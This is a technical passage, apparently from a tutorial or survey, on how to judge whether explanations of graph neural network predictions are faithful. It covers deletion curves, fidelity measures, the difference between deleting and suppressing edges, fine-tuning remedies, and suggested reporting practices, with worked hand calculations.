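GNN-LRP scores walks through the graph, and GNN-GI is a simpler version using gradient times input. SubgraphX searches for a connected subgraph with a high Shapley value. DeepLift comes from image classification. Two of the six methods do worse than random on Fidelity+. PGExplainer beats random by only 0.014 on Fidelity+ but by 0.19 on Fidelity−, so its apparent advantage depends heavily on which of the two a paper reports.

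Agarwal, Zitnik and Lakkaraju (2021), in *Probing GNN Explainers*, reached a more negative conclusion from nine real datasets, where random explanations, especially random edges, did as well as the published methods and sometimes better, and gradient methods did poorly. They made many copies of the target, each with slightly changed features and a few rewired edges. For each copy they compared the model's probabilities on the full input with its probabilities on the part that the explanation keeps, and they counted an explanation as faithful if the average difference was small.

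This test resembles Fidelity− more than a deletion curve, because it checks whether the kept part is enough to preserve the prediction and does not use the order within that part. The explanations also cover only the target's own features and direct links. Most papers in Cora have few direct links, so a random choice may well keep enough of them to preserve the prediction.

*GraphFramEx* compared twelve methods on ten real node-classification datasets, with GCNs as the default model. The methods included random scores, distance from the target, personalised PageRank (a random walk that keeps restarting at the target) and occlusion, which removes one edge at a time. Gradient methods generally did better than methods that perturb the input. For explanations of ten edges, saliency, a gradient method, had the highest average characterization score and took the least time. On the artificial benchmarks,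 personalised PageRank did best, although it doesn't use the model. A method that does best on planted patterns may therefore only be good at finding nodes close to the target.

#### Counting wins against random curves

Nerini and colleagues compare a method's ranking of edges with random rankings, using a score called pertinence. They remove edges one at a time in the order of the method's scores until the predicted class changes or 100 edges are gone. Pertinence is the share of steps at which the method's curve is strictly lower than a random-order curve, averaged over the random curves. It should be about 0.5 for a random ranking and 1 for a ranking whose curve is below every random curve at every step.

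Ties count as losses, so even the best possible ranking can score below 1. In the four-node graph, removing the neighbours in the best order, b, d, c, flips the class after one removal. A random order also starts with b a third of the time and ties, so the best order scores 0.67. Nerini and colleagues warn that frequent ties can push a score below 0.5 even if the ranking is no worse than random.

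The test covered eight methods on 100 targets per dataset, using two-layer GCNs and GATs. The table shows the node-classification results, averaged over Cora, BA-Shapes and a GitHub network. The test for features replaces their values with those of a typical node from another class.

| Method | Pertinence, edges | Pertinence, features | Edges removed before the class changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.87 | 0.94 | 37.0 |
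| Gradient times input | 0.86 | 0.94 | 38.4 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.84 | 0.61 | 39.6 |
| Deconvnet | 0.84 | 0.58 | 39.6 |
| LRP | 0.75 | 0.87 | 43.1 |
| Saliency | 0.68 | 0.61 | 42.1 |
| GNNExplainer | 0.54 | 0.90 | 42.8 |
| GraphMask | 0.43 | 0.52 | 61.4 |

Integrated gradients and gradient times input rank first on both kinds of score, with a negligible difference between them. Nerini and colleagues recommend gradient times input because integrated gradients take about 100 times as long. The edge counts in the last column vary widely between datasets and models, with standard deviations of 22 or more, so only GraphMask, another method that learns a mask, stands out.

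The gradient variants differ far more here than in Llorente and colleagues' tests, partly because those tests included only methods that leave out the input value and so cannot distinguish supporting neighbours from opposing ones.

GNNExplainer's 0.54 for edges is hard to reconcile with its first place in the loyalty study. GNNExplainer trains its mask with the model's gradients, so its weakness cannot be due only to the causes Nerini and colleagues give, which are a lack of access to the model's internals and a reliance on random perturbations. A more likely cause is that edge masks leave many edges nearly tied, so their order is close to arbitrary. Comparing the curve with random ones step by step would show this. Llorente and colleagues masked nodes instead and, for loyalty, counted only changes of class, so the two studies tested rather different things under the same name.

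#### The same score on different models

A benchmark result also depends on the network that the method explains. *On the Safety of Graph Representation Learning* (2026) applies the same method to different models. It scores edges by gradient saliency, takes the top 10% of edges within two hops of each target as the explanation, and reports 100 times the difference between the explanation's characterization score and that of random edges.

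| Dataset | GCN | GAT | GraphSAGE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 11.6 | 11.3 | 30.2 |
| CiteSeer | 5.4 | 3.4 | 12.0 |
| WikiCS (Wikipedia articles) | 23.7 | 25.8 | 51.8 |
| Elec-Computers (products) | 16.1 | 8.1 | 25.7 |

For a GCN, saliency beats random edges on all four datasets, but on CiteSeer the standard deviation over five training runs is 5.7, larger than the advantage. With GraphSAGE, another network that passes messages between neighbours, saliency's lead is more than twice as large on three of the four datasets. The method is the same throughout, so these differences come from the models, for instance from how strongly each one depends on a few edges. Saliency's margin over random order therefore applies only to the trained network it was measured on, and explaining a different GCN would require drawing the curves again.

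## What can a deletion curve not show?

The deletion curve depends on how the researcher removes a neighbour, even when the trained GCN and the ranking stay the same. The next table compares two rankings of the neighbours in the four-node graph under structural deletion, which recomputes the edge weights, and message suppression, which leaves them unchanged. Each figure, calculated by hand without ReLU, is the area under the logit curve, so a smaller figure means the logit falls faster.

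| Order of removal | Structural deletion | Message suppression |
|---|---|---|
| d, b, c | 0.410 | 0.171 |
| b, c, d | 0.539 | 0.100 |
| Mean of all six orders | 0.757 | 0.330 |

The order d, b, c does better under deletion, but b, c, d does better under suppression. Most of the reversal comes from the point where b and c have both been deleted or suppressed. Deletion raises the weight of a's self-loop, so z rises to 1 at that point and enlarges the area for b, c, d. Suppression does not raise that weight, and z is only 0.111.

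### When the kind of removal matters

Di Mauro and colleagues prove that deletion and suppression give the same output if every layer meets two conditions. First, a message of zero must leave the layer's result unchanged. Second, the factor on each message must not depend on which other edges exist. A sum meets the first condition, but an average does not. If a node averages the messages 2, 4 and 6, suppressing the 6 (setting it to zero) gives 2, while deleting that edge gives 3. A GCN adds up its messages but fails the second condition, because its edge weights depend on node degrees. Attention networks also fail the second condition. The graph isomorphism network (GIN), which adds up messages with a fixed weight of 1, meets both.

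The theorem concerns the hidden values of nodes, so it applies to classifying papers as well as molecules. Di Mauro and colleagues also tried removing every possible set of edges from a small irregular graph, using untrained networks. The largest gap between the two logits was 0 for GIN, 0.605 for a GCN and 0.715 for GATv2, an attention network.

Di Mauro and colleagues' main experiment tests whether a ranking does better under the kind of removal that produced it. They put a gate on every edge, open it gradually from 0 to 1, and compute integrated gradients for the gates. In the structural version, the gate acts before the network computes its edge weights, so partly closing one gate changes the weights of other edges. In the suppression version, the gate only scales the message. They draw deletion curves for both resulting rankings under both kinds of removal.

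The experiment covers 22 combinations of dataset and network, each with 40 trained models. In the nine combinations with GIN, which serve as controls, the two kinds of removal gave logits within 0.00001 of each other. Di Mauro and colleagues excluded two of the other 13 because their classifiers hardly beat guessing, leaving eight with GCNs and three with GATv2. For five of these 11, the next table shows how far each ranking led the other under its own kind of removal, measured by the area of the drop in the logit.

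| Dataset and network | Lead of structural ranking under deletion | Lead of suppression ranking under suppression | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| BA-MultiShapes, GCN | 1.491 | 1.632 | 3.123 |
| Mutagenicity, GCN | 0.892 | 0.222 | 1.114 |
| BACE, GATv2 | 0.333 | 0.200 | 0.533 |
| Synth-Dist, GCN | −0.112 | 1.243 | 1.131 |
| BA-2Motifs, GCN | −0.548 | 0.285 | −0.263 |

A positive sum means that the comparison between the two rankings depends on the kind of removal. The sum was positive in 10 of the 11 combinations. In nine of those, each ranking did better under its own kind of removal. The tenth was on Synth-Dist, an artificial task about the distance between two patterns, where the suppression ranking did better under both kinds.

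All nine datasets are for graph classification, so we cannot predict from these counts how often the same thing would happen on Cora. The effect there probably depends on how many links a paper has. Deleting one neighbour of a paper with three links raises the weights of its other links by 15%, or by more if those neighbours lose a link too. For a paper with 100 links, the increase is about 0.5%.

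Di Mauro and colleagues do not claim that either kind of removal is correct. They recommend choosing the one that fits the question, and drawing both curves if the question does not decide it. Drawing both doubles the number of model runs, and a different ranking may win on each curve. The user also has to choose between removing single messages and removing whole links, because an undirected link carries one message in each direction. When Di Mauro and colleagues ranked and removed whole links instead of single messages, each ranking won under its own kind of removal in all 11 combinations.

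### Tests that favour their own kind of score

The same experiment suggests that a removal test favours scores computed with the same operation. Leave-one-out removal and the Shapley value usually use the same deletion as the curve, so if they outperform gradients on it, the shared operation may be the only reason.

A mask trained with one kind of removal does not always score best when tested with that kind. Di Mauro and colleagues built two versions of GNNExplainer's mask, one for suppression and one for deletion, and each version beat the other under its own removal in only four of the 11 combinations. The rankings from different random starts often disagreed, so noise may have hidden part of the effect. When they kept one learned ranking fixed and changed only the test, the area under its curve differed clearly in seven of the 11 combinations. It was larger under suppression in five and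 under deletion in two.

A researcher can avoid the built-in advantage by testing each ranking with a kind of removal that its method did not use. But a poor result is then hard to interpret, because the ranking may still be accurate for the removal its method did use. Adding leave-one-out removal as a baseline seems more useful. The more complicated removal methods share its advantage, so they have to beat it to show that their extra computation improves the ranking.

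### Graphs unlike the training data

A network learns from complete graphs, so removing many edges can produce graphs unlike any it has seen. Its output may then change because the input is unfamiliar, whether or not the removed edges were important. Amara, El-Assady and Ying (2023) tested for this in *GInX-Eval*, using artificial edge rankings on graphs that contain a planted pattern. One ranking, called Inverse, puts the pattern's edges last. Removing edges in that order should not change accuracy while the pattern is intact, but accuracy fell anyway.

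To correct for this, they train the network a little further at each removal level, on training graphs that have lost their own top-ranked edges, and then measure accuracy on test graphs reduced in the same way. After this fine-tuning, removing edges in the Inverse order no longer lowered accuracy, while removing them in the Truth order lowered it sharply once 10% of the edges were gone.

The procedure also changed which methods did best. Amara and colleagues compared 12 explanation methods on six datasets for classifying whole graphs, using GIN and an attention network. Integrated gradients, Grad-CAM (another gradient method), occlusion and PGExplainer picked edges that were less informative than randomly chosen ones. GNNExplainer was about as good as the random and Truth rankings. Without fine-tuning, gradient methods and occlusion had looked better than GNNExplainer, so the gradient methods'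 good results on ordinary curves may partly reflect strange inputs.

But fine-tuning changes the model that the ranking was meant to explain. The new model can learn to use evidence that the old one ignored, so a drop in its accuracy measures only the lost information that the remaining input can't replace. On MUTAG, a set of molecules labelled by whether they cause mutations, the network still reached 85% accuracy after losing a random half of the edges. On most datasets, removing edges in random order lowered accuracy about as fast as removing them in the Truth order, which makes it hard to tell a good ranking from an uninformative one. Testing 12 methods at nine removal levels also takes 108 rounds of fine-tuning per network, and Amara and colleagues do not propose the procedure for routine use.

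Zheng, Shirani and colleagues (2024) describe another weakness of retraining, information leakage, in *F-Fidelity*. The explanation method uses the model's predictions to choose which parts to remove, so the pattern of gaps can reveal the class. If a method always removed the most-linked neighbour from papers of one class and the least-linked from papers of another, a retrained network could learn the classes from the gaps alone. Accuracy would stay high, and the method would look worse than it was.

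Citation networks pose a further difficulty because all the papers share one graph. The link between two papers may rank first for one of them and last for the other, so no single reduced graph has the right links removed for every training paper.

#### Removing less

Another approach, used in *Towards Robust Fidelity for Evaluating Explainability of Graph Neural Networks* (Zheng, Shirani and colleagues, 2023), keeps the trained model as it is and removes fewer edges. Fidelity+ normally removes every edge in the explanation, and Fidelity− removes every edge outside it. The modified measures remove each of these edges with a probability of 0.1 and average the result over 50 random draws.

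To test the new measures, they took graphs with planted patterns and damaged the correct explanation by known amounts, dropping some of its edges and adding others. They then checked whether each measure ranked the damaged explanations in the right order. The table shows the rank correlation between each measure and the amount of damage, for GCNs on two node-classification tasks. The ideal correlation is −1 for Fidelity+, which should fall as the damage grows, and 1 for Fidelity−, which should rise.

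| Task | Fidelity+ | Robust Fidelity+ | Fidelity− | Robust Fidelity− |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tree-Cycles | 0.229 | −0.990 | −0.210 | 0.990 |
| Tree-Grid | 0.095 | −1.000 | 0.457 | 1.000 |

The original Fidelity+ ranked explanations slightly worse than chance on both tasks, while the robust versions ranked them almost perfectly. With GIN on Tree-Grid, however, every version ranked them almost exactly backwards. Zheng and colleagues suspect that GIN generalises poorly on this task. They also acknowledge that neither the old measures nor the new ones account for the size of the explanation, so marking the whole graph as important gives a perfect score.

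A test that removes each edge with a small probability can miss effects that appear only when several neighbours disappear together. Suppose an explanation contains two edges, and the logit falls from 1 to 0 only if both are removed. If each edge is removed independently with probability 0.1, both are gone in 1% of draws, so the average drop is 0.01, compared with 1 when the whole explanation is removed.

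*F-Fidelity* combines the two remedies. It fine-tunes a copy of the model once, on inputs with randomly chosen parts missing, and uses that copy to test every explanation method. Since no explanation guides the fine-tuning, the pattern of missing parts cannot reveal the class. The test never removes more of an input than fine-tuning did. For example, if the limit is 10 parts out of 100 and a tester wants to remove half of a 40-part explanation, the procedure removes 10 parts instead of 20.

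Zheng and colleagues tested *F-Fidelity* by adding more and more random errors to a good explanation method, so they knew the correct order of quality. Their measure recovered this order better than earlier measures on images, text and time series. They did not test it on graphs, and it still uses a fine-tuned copy rather than the model that made the original prediction.

The problem of strange inputs may be milder for citation networks than for molecules. The average paper in Cora has about four links, so a paper that has lost some of its neighbours still looks ordinary. Deleting all of a hub's neighbours is a much more unusual change. Zeroing a neighbour's features also creates an unfamiliar input, a paper without words, and suppression produces sums that never occurred in training.

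### Neighbours that can replace each other

A deletion curve can give a redundant neighbour the same result as an irrelevant one. Suppose a target has neighbours u, v and w, each with the value 1, and removing a neighbour sets its value to 0. The logit is

z = 1 − ReLU(1 − x_u − x_v) + 0.2·x_w

Either u or v alone keeps the first part at 1, so leave-one-out gives u and v scores of 0 and w a score of 0.2. The gradients are also 0, 0 and 0.2, because the ReLU unit is inactive. These are again hand calculations.

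| Order of removal | None removed | One removed | Two removed | All removed | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| u, v, w | 1.2 | 1.2 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.667 |
| w, u, v | 1.2 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 | 0.867 |
| u, w, v | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.0 | 0 | 0.933 |
| Mean of all six orders | 1.2 | 1.133 | 0.733 | 0 | 0.822 |

Leave-one-out and the plain gradient both rank the nodes in the order w, u, v, which does worse than random order. The Shapley value and integrated gradients with a zero baseline give 0.5 to u, 0.5 to v and 0.2 to w, and their order has the smallest area. So far, the better ranking has also had the better deletion curve.

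Now take a different model, z = x_v + 0.2·x_w, which doesn't use u. Removing u, v and w in turn gives 1.2, 1.2, 0.2 and 0, the same curve as before. This curve alone can't show whether u is a full substitute for v or has no effect. Removing the neighbours in the reverse order separates the two models here. The one with substitutes gives 1.2, 1.0, 1.0 and 0, and the other gives 1.2, 1.0, 0 and 0.

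With more neighbours, two deletion orders are not enough, because any group might contain substitutes. Testing every pair among 200 neighbours takes 19,900 model runs, and testing every group of three takes about 1.3 million. Amara and colleagues describe how, when edges are correlated, accuracy typically stays level as the top edges are removed, then drops suddenly when the last of the group is removed. This pattern is a reason to test groups, starting with neighbours that share a topic.

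If the curve removes several neighbours at once, their opposing effects can cancel in a similar way. In the four-node graph, setting the feature of d to zero lowers z by 0.408, and zeroing that of c raises it by 0.510. Zeroing both together raises z by only 0.102. Removing neighbours one at a time avoids this but takes one model run per neighbour instead of ten per target.

### The order of the scores and their size

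A deletion curve uses only the order of the scores. In the four-node graph, gradient times input, leave-one-out and the Shapley value all rank the neighbours in the order b, d, c, so they share one curve, although their scores for d range from 0.055 to 0.408. The curve therefore cannot support claims about amounts, such as that one neighbour mattered twice as much as another.

Other measures do test the amounts. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) describes one called explanation infidelity. It uses the scores to predict the effect of each of many changes to the input, then averages the squared differences between the predicted and real effects. The next table adapts it to the four-node graph by structurally deleting each of the seven possible sets of neighbours and predicting the drop in z from the sum of their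 scores.

| Score | b | c | d | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 0.444 | −0.510 | 0.408 | 0.196 |
| Leave-one-out deletion | 0.981 | −0.866 | 0.117 | 0.059 |
| Shapley value with deletion | 0.737 | −1.061 | 0.055 | 0.028 |

Scores with identical deletion curves have errors that differ by a factor of seven. The error also depends on which changes the test makes. If the test deleted only single neighbours, leave-one-out would have no error. If it zeroed features instead of deleting nodes, gradient times input would have no error, because the network is linear.

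### What an average hides

Most published curves are averages over many targets, and very different sets of predictions can have the same average. If the probability of the original class falls from 0.9 to 0.1 for half the papers and stays at 0.9 for the rest, the average is 0.5, the same as if the probability had fallen to 0.5 for every paper.

A deletion curve that plots accuracy can understate how many predictions change, because changes in opposite directions cancel. Suppose that deleting the top neighbours turns 60 correct predictions among 1,000 into wrong ones and 40 wrong predictions into correct ones. Accuracy drops by two percentage points, but a count of changed predictions would include all 100.

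The choice of output can change the result of a comparison. In Di Mauro and colleagues' experiment, how the two rankings compared depended on the kind of removal in 10 of 11 combinations for the logit, nine for the margin and 10 for the probability. These were not always the same combinations, and BA-2Motifs with a GCN showed the effect only for the probability. Averaging over depth also hid a change of sign. For the logit, the sum for BA-2Motifs was 0.43 in two-layer GCNs and −0.18, −0.92 and −0.38 in networks with three, four and five layers. The reported −0.263 is the mean of these four values.

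Researchers can show the spread by plotting the middle half of the curves along with the average. Di Mauro and colleagues compute their uncertainty from ten training runs and do not treat graphs or removal steps as independent repetitions, because all the graphs tested on one model share that model's peculiarities. An error bar computed from a thousand Cora papers explained with a single GCN can be very narrow and still be a poor guide to the results for another GCN trained on the same data. Training and testing ten GCNs takes ten times as long as training and testing one.

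Someone who needs to explain one prediction should draw the curve for that target, because a ranking method with a good average over other targets may still do no better than random order on this one. With ten removal steps and 30 random orders, this takes about 300 model runs.

### Faithfulness measures that disagree

Fidelity and the deletion curve are two of many faithfulness measures. *Reconsidering Faithfulness in Regular, Self-Explainable, and Domain Invariant GNNs* (Azzolin, Longa and colleagues, 2025) shows that many of these measures follow one template. The tester changes the graph, either inside the explanation or outside it, and measures how much the output moves. The measures differ in which changes they allow and how they measure the movement. Azzolin and colleagues prove that allowing a different set of changes can shift an explanation's score by as much as the scale permits.

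They also found that rankings reversed in practice. On graphs with planted patterns, they compared three networks that produce their own explanations. When the tester could both remove edges and replace the rest of the graph with part of another graph, LECI scored 81 and GSAT scored 78. When the tester could only remove a fixed number of edges, GSAT scored 84 and LECI scored 82. These gaps are about as large as the variation between training runs, so the proof is stronger evidence than these scores.

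Azzolin and colleagues prove that Fidelity+ and its robust version do not depend on how many irrelevant edges an explanation contains. For example, suppose each node in a line sends its message to the next, and a one-layer network classifies the last node. Only that node and its direct neighbour affect the result. An explanation containing just these two gets the same Fidelity+ as one containing the whole line, because removing either explanation cuts the last node off from its neighbour. Azzolin and colleagues propose removing a fixed number of randomly chosen edges from the explanation instead. An explanation with many irrelevant edges then often loses only irrelevant ones, and scores lower. When they enlarged GSAT's explanations from 30% to 90% of the edges, the robust Fidelity+ rose from 18 to 21 and their measure fell from 54 to 34.

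A full deletion curve is better than Fidelity+ at detecting irrelevant nodes at the top of a ranking, because they make the curve start flat. But irrelevant nodes ranked just below the relevant ones don't worsen a method's curve, however high their scores.

Azzolin and colleagues call an explanation strictly faithful if every change inside it affects the output and no change outside it does. For networks that always distinguish different neighbourhoods, they prove that the only strictly faithful explanation of a node's class is its entire receptive field. That explanation is the same whatever the trained weights are, so the user learns nothing about the model from it. The proof does not cover plain GCNs in general, because they need not distinguish all neighbourhoods, but a user will usually have to accept some unfaithfulness to get a short list.

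Shanklin and colleagues attribute the disagreement to choices that the word "faithful" leaves open: which changes to compare, which response counts in the explanation's favour and how to combine the results. They show that explanation infidelity and the two measures that correspond to Fidelity+ and Fidelity− can each rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. In their view, the setting has to justify the choices. Their example is the notice US lenders must send when they refuse credit, stating the principal reasons. They examined a bank's proposed procedure for selecting those reasons and found that the purpose of the notice supports some of the procedure's choices and leaves others open. A lender using a GCN would face the same problem in deciding whether "without this neighbour" means deletion or zeroing.

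### Explanations unrelated to the reasoning

Some explanations pass these tests even though they have nothing to do with how the model makes its predictions. Azzolin, Teso and colleagues (2026) study self-explaining networks in *GNN Explanations that do not Explain and How to Find Them*. These networks have an extractor, which picks out part of the graph as the explanation, and a classifier, which receives only that part.

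In one example, every graph contains red and blue nodes, one green node and one violet node, and the class depends on whether the blue nodes outnumber the red ones. The extractor can count the red and blue nodes itself, then pass on the green node for one class and the violet node for the other, so the classifier only has to recognise green or violet. The network then classifies every graph correctly, but its explanations never include a red or blue node.

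The usual measures can miss this. If a tester keeps only the green node and runs the network again, there are no red or blue nodes left, so their counts tie at 0. Ties go to green in this example, so the prediction stays the same. Removing random edges does not help either, because the colour counts do not depend on edges.

Azzolin and colleagues deliberately trained three kinds of self-explaining network to produce such explanations on four datasets, and accuracy mostly stayed close to normal. They then counted how many of these explanations each measure rejected when limited to 50 changes per graph. Several measures rejected almost none in at least one setting, including Fidelity− on sentences labelled by sentiment and Fidelity+ on MUTAG. Similar explanations also appeared in networks that nobody had manipulated.

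Azzolin and colleagues' measure keeps the explanation in place, adds back many different parts of the rest of the graph, and records the largest change in the output. In the example, adding only blue nodes to the green one flips the class, which shows that the explanation is false. Where other measures rejected almost no explanations, this one rejected about half or more. It can reject a good explanation because an unusual graph confused the network, but Azzolin and colleagues accept these false alarms because they consider them less harmful than trusting a false explanation. The measure does not detect when an explanation includes irrelevant nodes along with the relevant ones.

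An ordinary GCN doesn't use gradient or removal scores to make its prediction, so they can't carry a hidden code of this kind. But the tests' weakness still applies to these scores. Azzolin and colleagues note that the same trick works when each node's class depends on its red and blue neighbours. A ten-step deletion curve also tests only ten of the possible sets of neighbours, all taken from a single ordering of the neighbours.

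### Planted answers

Artificial graphs with planted patterns may not avoid these problems. The researcher knows which nodes determine the class, but the trained model may not use them. Suppose a model learns to recognise the "house" pattern, a square with a triangle on top, from the triangle alone. A method that correctly reports this would score lower for omitting the rest of the house. *BAGEL* (2022), a benchmark for explanations of graph networks, makes the same point about ground truth in general. *Demystifying Graph Neural Network Explanations* (2021) finds common pitfalls in how researchers generate synthetic data.

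Faber and colleagues (2021) built three test tasks of their own, called infection, community and saturation. They argue in *When Comparing to Ground Truth is Wrong* that a faithful method cannot find planted edges that the network does not use. Planted patterns are therefore useful only if the researcher checks that the model depends on them. Amara and colleagues' fine-tuning offers one such check, but random order did about as well as the planted answer on most of their datasets. The good results for robust fidelity also rest on planted patterns, so they show that the measure agrees with the researcher's answer, and only indirectly that it agrees with the model.

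Some users care more about what really causes a class than about how the model predicts it. In *Quantifying Explanation Quality in Graph Neural Networks using Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, Zhang, Betala and Agarwal (2026) point out that high fidelity does not show that an explanation reflects how the data arose. They use the explanations to guide the training of a new network, then measure whether it does better than an unguided one on graphs unlike those in the training data, such as heavier molecules. This tests how well an explanation method identifies the real cause. It would be the wrong test of faithfulness to a GCN that relies on misleading links, because a faithful explanation of that GCN should include them.

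### What to report with a curve

Azzolin and colleagues argue that nobody can interpret a faithfulness score without knowing the settings behind it, and that a bank which certifies its own explanations should not be free to withhold them. Di Mauro and colleagues ask for four settings, which are the kind of removal, the output, the target class and the unit of removal. For the neighbours of a GCN's target node, a careful report would give these details:

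- whether the researcher deleted nodes, zeroed their features or silenced their messages, and whether the GCN recomputed its edge weights
- whether each step removed nodes, links or single messages, and how many
- whether the curve shows the logit, the margin, the probability, unchanged predictions or accuracy, and for which class
- whether the ranking used signed scores or absolute sizes, and how it broke ties
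- the result for random order and for leave-one-out removal, with the number of shuffles
- the number of targets and of separately trained models, and the spread across each
- whether any step fine-tuned the model, since the curve then describes a different one

In the four-node graph, for example, the report on gradient times input would state that the order b, d, c came from signed scores. Deleting one node at a time and recomputing the weights gave an area of 0.122 under the positive-class logit curve, compared with a mean of 0.757 over all six orders. Suppression instead of deletion gave an area of −0.015, compared with a mean of 0.330. In both cases the predicted class changed after the first removal. The ranking beat random order under both kinds of removal, but this was tested on only one target and one set of weights.
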